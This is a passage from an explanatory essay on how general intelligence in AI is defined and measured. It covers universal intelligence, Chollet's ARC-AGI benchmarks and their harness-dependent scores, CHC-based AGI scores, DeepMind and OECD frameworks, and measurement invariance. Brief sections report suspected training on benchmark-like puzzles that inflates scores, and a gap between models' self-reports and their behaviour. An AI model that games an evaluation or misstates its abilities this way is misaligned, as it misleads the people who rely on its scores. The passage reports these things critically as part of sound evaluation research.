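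The world itself might supply the right weights. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that the theorem holds for a set of equally likely problems exactly when shuffling which solutions get which values in any of those problems always gives a problem that is also in the set. They argue that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to form such a set. For example, nearby points on a map usually have similar heights, so a map with its heights shuffled at random would not describe a real landscape.

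*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about data. Almost all random data cannot be compressed. The probability that a program can shorten a random string of bits by 21 bits or more is less than one in a million. But when the researchers trained neural networks on real images and tables of data, they could use the networks to compress the correct labels. The compressed labels usually took up much less space than the originals, even after counting the size of the network.

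They also found that real problems from different fields have some structure in common. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, rearranged the entries as if they were pixels, and gave them to networks designed to recognise images. The networks learned from these tables even though the data has no spatial structure, and the researchers derived mathematical guarantees that accounted for most of the networks' performance. This is good evidence that one learning method can work well on a wide range of real problems, and it refutes the claim that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out general-purpose AI.

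*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) reports David Wolpert's reply to arguments of this kind: as many weightings of problems favour one method as favour its rival, so equal weights represent the average case. The paper responds that any weighting, including equal weights, needs a justification. That seems right. Counting the possible weightings gives no reason to treat them all as equally plausible, and the success of general-purpose learning methods on real data is evidence against equal weights. But this evidence concerns the problems that people collect data on, so a measure that relies on it describes how well a system suits our world and our interests.

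### Whether simpler environments deserve more weight

Even if some environments should count for more, they need not be the simplest ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. Manski, an economist who studies how to make decisions when data cannot settle which assumptions are true, and Dominitz know of no "serious foundation" for believing that simpler environments are more likely than complex ones. They argue that people disagree about what simplicity means, and that the world contains both simple things, such as elementary particles, and complex things made of them, such as galaxies. They also question why a scientist should pick one hypothesis when several fit the evidence, instead of making predictions under each.

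Legg and Hutter's formula gives an exact definition of simplicity once someone has chosen a reference machine, so the charge of vagueness does not quite fit. But the disagreement about what counts as simple then becomes a disagreement about which machine to choose. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments answer part of the objection by showing that real data sets are far simpler than random ones. However, an environment could be much simpler than a random one and still be very complex, and the experiments do not show that an environment's weight should halve with every extra bit of complexity.

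Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment whose description is 20 bits longer than another's has about a millionth of the weight. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. As Hibbard noted, a finite number of environments determines almost all of an agent's score on any reference machine. An agent could fail in every sufficiently complex environment and lose almost none of its score. Work as complicated as reading medical scans would have a negligible effect on the score unless the designer built that particular job into the reference machine.

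Hibbard also questioned whether Occam's razor applies here, because it is a rule for choosing among answers, whereas the environments in the formula act as questions. Longer programs often pose harder questions, so a test of intelligence might give them more weight. Legg and Hutter defend their weights by distinguishing complexity from difficulty. A very complicated environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They wanted to reward agents for expecting simple explanations, and such agents do best when simple environments count most. This explains why the weights suit their idea of intelligence, but it gives a buyer no reason to think they suit the work a system will do.

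### Whether the weights amount to a purpose

Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that when researchers present a suite of tasks, or an infinite set of weighted environments, as a model of generality, it "in fact defines a specific task", which is to get the highest score on that evaluation. In their example, two tests count equally. One agent scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second, and another scores 0.5 on both, so the measure treats them as equally intelligent. The first agent would come out ahead, 0.6 to 0.5, if the first test counted for 60% of the total, and behind, 0.4 to 0.5, if it counted for 40%.

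Their argument is part of a broader theory that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its surroundings. One of their examples is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who can find his way around Manhattan much better with a notebook. They conclude that nobody can compare the intelligence of agents in different contexts, and that AGI in the strict sense is impossible. The point about weights doesn't depend on these stronger claims, because even when two agents take the same tests under the same conditions, the weights help determine which one scores higher overall.

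The word "specific" could mislead, because a specific task can be very broad. The decathlon is a single event with its own scoring tables, and changing the tables could change the winner of a close contest, but nobody could win by being good only at the shot put. Similarly, universal intelligence on a reasonable reference machine gives some goals more weight than others but still rewards breadth. A high score would be evidence that an agent can pursue many different goals in simple environments.

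Suppose a company knows how often it will face each kind of problem and how much success at each is worth. It can calculate the value it expects from a system by multiplying the system's performance on each kind of problem by that problem's frequency and worth, then adding the results. Universal intelligence is the same calculation with different weights. Any set of weights therefore describes the needs of some possible user. Legg and Hutter's weights describe a user whose problems come from programs written at random for the reference machine, which is not how a hospital or law firm gets its problems.

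A formal definition can therefore avoid choosing tasks by hand or fixing a single goal for every agent, but someone must still decide how much success at one goal is worth compared with success at another. In an effectiveness evaluation, the people who deploy the system decide this by stating what they want it to do. In universal intelligence, the person who chooses the reference machine decides it instead, without reference to any use.

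## Can general intelligence be measured by how efficiently a system learns?

Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned, and could probably learn other difficult things too. A chess computer's skill is much weaker evidence of this, because its programmers may have built in what it needs for chess and nothing else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) concluded that skill at a fixed task cannot show how intelligent a machine is, however hard the task, because developers can reach any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills.

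Chollet still thought that a test of skill was the right way to judge a system built for one task. A law firm that needs software to find relevant emails can therefore test how well it finds them, without asking how it acquired that skill. IEEE's committee would call that an effectiveness evaluation. Chollet wanted to measure something different, and he thought tests of skill fall short when people need a system to cope with situations its creators did not plan for, or want to use it for another purpose.

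### Intelligence as learning efficiency

Leaving out some details, Chollet defines a system's intelligence as the average, over every task in some chosen set, of

*ω* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

- The set of tasks is the *scope*.
- *ω* (omega) is the value that the evaluator places on reaching a required level of skill at the task.
- *GD* is the generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is high if a solution that fits the training examples would still fail in the situations that come up later.
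- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system had before it started training.
- *E* stands for experience, the amount of relevant information that the training provided. It can exceed 1 if the system needs to see the same information many times.

Suppose two programs learn a new board game to the same standard, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both. The first began with a tenth of the solution (*P* = 0.1) and learned the rest from a few games (*E* = 0.3), so it scores 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The second began with half the solution (*P* = 0.5) and needed far more practice (*E* = 0.7), so it scores 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. By this measure, the first program is three times as intelligent as the second.

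Chollet defines *GD*, *P* and *E* using Kolmogorov complexity, so, as with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate them exactly. The scope and the values of *ω* also affect the ranking, much as the weights do in universal intelligence. A system that learns spatial puzzles efficiently and languages slowly will rank higher if the scope contains more puzzles.

Chollet sets the scope to the range of things that people can learn. That is a natural choice for comparing machines with people, and it is much broader than a target purpose such as finding emails. The designer of an actual test has to narrow it further.

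### Grid puzzles that people find easy

To put the idea into practice, Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to recolour the largest shape. The tasks draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from early childhood and which includes simple geometry and the idea that objects persist.

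This design scores test takers by the share of tasks they solve and does not calculate Chollet's formula. It is meant to put them all in the same position by using knowledge they all have and giving them only a few examples. The score measures learning efficiency only if no test taker has had extra preparation.

For several years the benchmark was very hard for AI. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through huge numbers of possible programs. The best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. Ordinary language models improved at most other tests as companies trained them on more data, but did badly on this one. Scores rose quickly once OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built models that reason at length before they answer. The foundation considers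 the benchmark a success because it detected an important change in what AI could do.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its tasks need several steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds on each one instead of 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top competition score of 24%. By November 2026, the best commercial models were scoring above 95% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results* table.

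Some of this improvement may come from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like those in the public set, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the correct solutions. After millions of such puzzles, little in the hidden set is new to the model. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are ARC's colour codes, but the foundation's prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much the training raised its score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that ARC scores are evidence of understanding only when they come with information about how the system reached them.

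### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to reach it. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

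Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games and unlike the others. They also made it harder to prepare by making only 25 of the 135 games public. The hidden games are more difficult and use mostly different mechanics.

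Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that some people solved each game, though a typical person might not solve them all.

### Relative Human Action Efficiency

The score for ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions a player needs. The foundation calls it Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level, it takes the people who finished and ranks them by how many actions they used. The baseline is the number used by the person in the middle. If *h* is this baseline and *a* is the number of actions the AI used, the score for the level is

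*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>

If the baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 40, its efficiency is 20/40, or 0.5. Squaring that gives a score of 25%. An AI that took 200 actions would score 1%, but the foundation stops a run at five times the human median, when completing the level would score about 4%.

The 1.15 caps the credit an AI can get for beating the baseline. Without it, an AI that found a two-action shortcut through a 20-action level would have an efficiency of 10, and that level would outweigh the rest. The equation applies the cap before squaring, so an AI can score at most about 132% on a level, although the text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum as 115%.

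The score for a game is a weighted average of its levels. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. Here is how an AI might do in one game:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 25 | 132% (capped) |
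| 5 | 5 | 40 | not finished | 0% |

The weighted average is about 55%. A second cap limits the score for a game to the weighted share of levels the AI finished, which here is 10/15, or 67%. An AI that finished the first four levels with the highest possible score on each would average 88%, but its score for the game would be capped at 67%. The overall result is the average across all games.

An AI can score 100% on a game without matching the baseline on every level, because a fast level can make up for a slow one. But a typical person would score well below 100%, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. OpenAI later used the foundation's records to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

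Nobody deploys an AI system to play these games, so ARC-AGI-3 has no target purpose in the IEEE committee's sense. Its designers still had to decide what counts as doing well. They count actions in the game but not thinking time, so an AI that considers each move for an hour can score as highly as one that moves at once. Squaring each level's efficiency can also change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent has an efficiency of 0.6 on each of two equally weighted levels, and another has 1.0 on one and 0.1 on the other. The first agent has the higher average efficiency, 0.60 to 0.55, but after squaring, the second leads, about 0.51 to 0.36. The foundation sensibly squared the efficiencies to separate nearly human play from much clumsier play, but someone who needed steady performance might prefer the unsquared average.

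RHAE also counts only the experience a system gains during the game, leaving out the priors it brings from training, which are an important part of Chollet's formula. A model that had practised on a million similar games could score very highly because it had little left to learn, but by Chollet's definition it would deserve less credit for that score.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, the best result was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

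That puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this result to the *harness*, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

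OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning from move to move and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The 38.3% should be compared with the 13.3%, not with the 7.8%, which came from the harder hidden games. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it uses one standard set-up, without any provider's special settings, so that comparisons are fair.

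In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's next model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and the run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

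The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without explaining that the harnesses were different.

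By late November, ARC Prize's table listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached this score with an adapter and got 70.3% with the standard harness. Other companies' models showed similar gaps:

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
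| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The foundation's table does not list the harness used for Fable's 97.7%, but it was presumably an adapter, since the score is far above Fable's score with the standard harness. If so, changing the harness reverses the order of the two leading models. Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness and about two points behind without it.

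### Scoring a model or a whole system

The foundation has good reason to distrust some harnesses. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game. The harness's builders had supplied a strategy that suited some games and was useless in others. A high score from such a system mostly reflects the builders' intelligence, which *ARC-AGI-3* says the official leaderboard is meant to exclude.

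That objection doesn't apply in the same way to an adapter that preserves a model's reasoning. Remembering recent reasoning helps with almost any long task, and OpenAI trained its models to work that way and sells them with those settings. Astra's gains also extended across the hidden games, whereas the hand-built strategies failed to carry over to unfamiliar public games. Testing such a model with the standard harness is a little like making a chess player forget every thought between moves and rely on a notepad. Some players would cope better than others, but the result would be a poor guide to how well they normally play.

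The standard harness therefore does not measure what a model can do by itself. A language model needs some software to show it the game and pass on its moves, and every version of that software gives the model some kind of memory. Even when every model uses the same harness, it can suit one model better than another. A score for the whole system as it will run in practice is usually more useful to a buyer. The same difficulty arose with Amazon's face-recognition service, whose error rate depended on the threshold the operator chose.

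The foundation's annual competition tests whole systems more openly. Entrants build software for the benchmark and must run it without internet access on limited hardware. According to Faisal's report of the December 4 results, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24%, and the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first prize in the research paper contest. They gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code.

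A rival entry shows how much engineering can contribute to one of these scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The agent uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that Frieder compressed to fit the permitted hardware. It tests guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions, then records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can consult later. Frieder did not train the model on the test games and credits the result to many design and training choices working together, so it would be hard to say how much of the score is due to the model.

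### Whether a perfect score measures AGI

OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best systems. This is true of scores with an adapter, but scores with the standard harness can still improve, and nobody has won the $700,000 grand prize in the offline ARC-AGI-3 competition.

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it designs each benchmark to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that ability. It treats a low score as evidence that a system falls short, but it does not treat saturation as proof of AGI, because a perfect score shows only that this particular test no longer reveals a gap. This reasoning is sound, since the definition covers any human skill and 135 games without language test very few of them.

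Critics go further and question how much the games have to do with general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, credits Chollet's approach with catching a failure that high scores on familiar tasks can hide. But it warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI, called the September result impressive but not proof of AGI. He thought the key unknown was how robust Astra's ability to model unfamiliar games would be, and he expected it to have many problems with open-ended work in the real world.

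The scores themselves provide some evidence for the critics' view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are almost level on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Differences in harness might explain part of this gap, but it suggests that skill at one kind of abstract puzzle can be a poor guide to skill at another, even when the same organisation designs both to measure general intelligence. Faisal also mentions a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Such a small model could hardly have broad abilities, so a middling score on that benchmark does not require them.

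The results for large commercial models are harder to dismiss. Companies built these models for general use, and by the time Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3, it was also helping to solve open problems in mathematics, so its score probably reflects more than skill with coloured grids. But outsiders cannot check how many similar games a company's models were trained on, so they cannot tell how much of the score comes from efficient learning and how much from preparation.

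The foundation has changed its account of what AI still lacks as the scores have risen. In the spring of 2026, it argued that AI could reason well only in areas where its training had given it enough knowledge and where a computer could check the answers. An older page on ARC Prize's website said only humans were capable of open-ended innovation and discovery. By December, when AI had contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the foundation accepted that AI could work exhaustively through open problems once people had stated them formally. It now says AI still falls short at invention, meaning creating new ideas rather than applying known ones, and plans to test for this with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

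Choosing each new test to expose what current AI does badly is a good way to direct research, but it changes the scope from one version to the next, so the scores do not form a single scale. A system could score 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and 10% on ARC-AGI-4 without having become less intelligent, and neither percentage would show how much of the full range of human skills it can learn.

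## Can the structure of human cognition serve as a yardstick for machines?

The games in ARC-AGI-3 test only a few human mental abilities. To cover the rest, a test designer needs a list of them, and psychologists have spent more than a century compiling one. Several research groups now use similar lists to measure machines.

The best-known list is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after three psychologists. It comes from *factor analysis*, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who know more words also tend to know more history, a psychologist may attribute both to a single ability, such as acquired knowledge.

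CHC arranges human abilities in three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which things go together or scanning a picture quickly. The middle layer groups them into broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and processing speed. People who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others, so the top layer is a single factor called general intelligence, or *g*. Psychologists still argue about parts of the model, but almost all major IQ tests now follow it, at least loosely.

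### Scoring a machine on ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses CHC to score AI systems from 0% to 100%. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

Their score covers ten domains based on CHC's broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. They divide each domain's points among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, induction is worth up to 4 points and planning only 1. Many of the tasks come from psychologists' tests for people, and some are simple, as the examples below show.

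| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
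| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick out a rotated copy of a shape | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React as fast as possible to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

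Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. Both also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, and it was too slow with pictures and sound to do well on most of the speed tests.

The score is based on a list of tasks, with no fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system on them and judge whether it succeeds, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders may reach different totals. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes what a 2025 model could do and is of little use for judging current ones.

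A score of 100% is also a higher standard than the definition suggests, because it requires mastering every tested ability. Many people with university degrees would presumably fall short.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against giving models credit for workarounds. A model that can't form long-term memories can reread a long record of past conversations, and one that hallucinates can look facts up online. They argue that these workarounds are costly, break down over days or weeks of work, and hide the missing ability. That is a good reason to disregard them when asking whether a machine has the same faculties as a person. But a law firm needs to know whether the system will still follow the client's instructions next week, and a workaround that achieves this at an acceptable price serves the firm as well as a real memory would.

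The score is not meant to measure that kind of success. Its creators say it leaves out specialised, economically valuable know-how and does not directly predict automation. They also accept that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. GPT-5 would average 75% for a user who cared only about knowledge, reading and writing, reasoning and memory retrieval, but 30% for one who needed only hearing, speed and memory storage.

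### What an average hides

A system's average score can look close to human level even if the system forgets everything it learns. For example, a system that scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth, long-term memory storage, averages 81%. Hendrycks and colleagues recognised this problem, compared it to amnesia, and recommended publishing a system's scores in all ten domains alongside the total.

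Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed changing the total itself. An ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. Fourati argues that general intelligence doesn't work like this, because human abilities depend on one another and a complex machine is often limited by its weakest part. The proposed alternative is a family of averages called *generalised means*:

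*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub> are the scores in the *n* domains, and *p* controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness.

- When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean.
- As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root.
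- When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more.
- As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

The table compares the uneven system, which has nine scores of 90% and one of zero, with a system that scores 70% in every domain.

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.25 | *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven system | 81% | 73% | 59% | 0% |
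| Even system | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The uneven system ranks higher only when *p* is above about 0.42, so the choice of *p* determines which system ranks higher. Fourati avoided picking one value by averaging the results over every *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% (an earlier version of its published total) to 24%.

Averaging over a range is still a choice, and this range penalizes low scores severely. A system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in the tenth would get less than 40%. Fourati also replaced each zero with a tiny positive number, described as a minimal detectable competence, because some of the calculations fail with zeros. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although the true figure is zero. If the tiny number had been a thousand times smaller, the mean would have been 8%.

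The measure is more useful for finding which improvement would help most. Fourati imagined a successor to GPT-5 that scored 30% for memory storage and was otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to roughly 55%.

As further support, Fourati points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because the two tests have no common unit, so there is no reason to expect a given level of ability to produce the same percentage on both.

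Whether one failure should ruin a score depends on what the system is for. A system that can't hear can still review contracts, so a zero for auditory processing shouldn't count against it there, but the same zero would disqualify it from answering a telephone.

### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a framework called Levels of AGI, which rates performance separately from generality. Performance is how well a system does compared with people, with five levels: emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A chess program that beats everyone is superhuman in performance but narrow in generality. The framework also grades autonomy separately.

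DeepMind placed the leading language models of the time at "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level. No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level that best matches what most people had meant by AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that DeepMind's framework describes what a good set of tests must do but doesn't supply the tests.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out how DeepMind would build them. One of the authors is Shane Legg, who had earlier tried to define intelligence with a formula that makes no reference to people. The new framework starts from human psychology and neuroscience, and it lists ten faculties. Eight are basic:

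- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Problem solving and social cognition complete the list, and each of them combines several of the basic faculties.

The test protocol has three stages:

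1. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have trained on them, and they should vary in format and difficulty. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
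3. Evaluators work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer people would be worse than the system on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, a system at the median on each would outperform only about one person in a thousand on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but could still be well below half. By the same reasoning, most people probably fall below the median on at least one faculty.

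The protocol tests a whole system, including any built-in tools, because users rarely get the model alone. But if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its searching instead of its memory. Harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 create a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

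They say a cognitive profile can't replace a test of the job. They call it "absolutely critical" to evaluate a system on the important work it will do in a particular deployment. For example, they expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

The profiles in their paper describe three hypothetical systems, and good tests for several faculties did not yet exist. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a $200,000 contest to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

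*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) has since profiled real systems by rating them on eight dimensions. Google's two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates. The systems differed more in their general level than in their relative strengths and weaknesses. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among their strongest abilities, while planning and object permanence were among their weakest.

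Object permanence is the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight. People acquire it in infancy, so there is no reason to include it in an intelligence test for adults. Factor analysis of adults' scores couldn't reveal it either, because the method only detects abilities on which people differ. A list of abilities based only on differences between adults may therefore omit things that every adult can do and some machines can't.

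### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its mostly wealthy member countries, has published its own AI Capability Indicators in a trial version. They rate AI from level 1 to level 5 on nine separate scales, with no overall score. Here are seven of the ratings:

| Scale | Level of current AI |
|---|---|
| Language | About 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 for specialised planning software; mixed for language models |
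| Creativity | Up to 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 |
| Vision | 3 |

The other two scales cover manipulation and robotic intelligence. Several of the ratings are based on GPT-4, ChatGPT 4o and other models that companies have since replaced, so those ratings don't reliably describe AI in late 2026.

The evidence behind the ratings varies. For vision, the OECD's experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and found only three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also rated 32 component abilities, using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT 4o's own answers. For knowledge, learning and memory, they judged systems mainly by their design.

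An average of the nine levels would mean little, because the same number stands for different standards on different scales. Level 5 in vision means seeing as well as a person does. In creativity, a system matches the general population at level 4 and world-class creators at level 5. Keeping the scales separate avoids treating these standards as equal and lets a reader ignore the scales that don't matter for a particular use. But even the most relevant scale covers too many tasks for a system's level to show how well it will do one of them.

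### Whether the same score means the same thing

People who can hold more information in working memory usually reason better, so a psychologist can learn something about a person's reasoning from a memory test. GPT-4 did not fit this pattern, earning full marks for remembering and rearranging short pieces of text but zero for reasoning.

Professional exams can mislead in the same way. People expect a lawyer who has passed the bar exam not to invent cases. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that publicity about language models passing the exam encourages misplaced trust. They describe how a judge punished three American lawyers for citing fake cases generated by an AI. They want researchers to stop giving AI systems tests designed for people and to develop new tests for AI instead. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both *Position* and *A Definition of AGI*.

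Their main objection concerns *measurement invariance*. A test has this property if test takers with the same level of an ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols:

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

*X* is the test score, *ξ* (xi) is the ability the test is meant to measure, *g* is the group, and *F* is the distribution of scores. The equation means that people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

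The property fails in this invented example. A person's score on a test is 10 plus 0.8 times their ability, ignoring chance. A language model's score is 60 plus 0.2 times its ability, because it has seen many similar questions. If both score 70, the person's ability is 75 and the model's is 50. Applying the human formula to the model would put its ability at 75, which is 50% too high.

To detect this, psychologists give a test to many members of both groups and compare how strongly each question relates to the underlying ability. That is hard to do with AI. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 language models, but many were variants of a few originals. Researchers also haven't agreed whether a model should count as one individual or as a whole population.

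The clearest failures come from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study that gave three language models a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group together the way human answers do. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and sometimes a better score went with worse behaviour.

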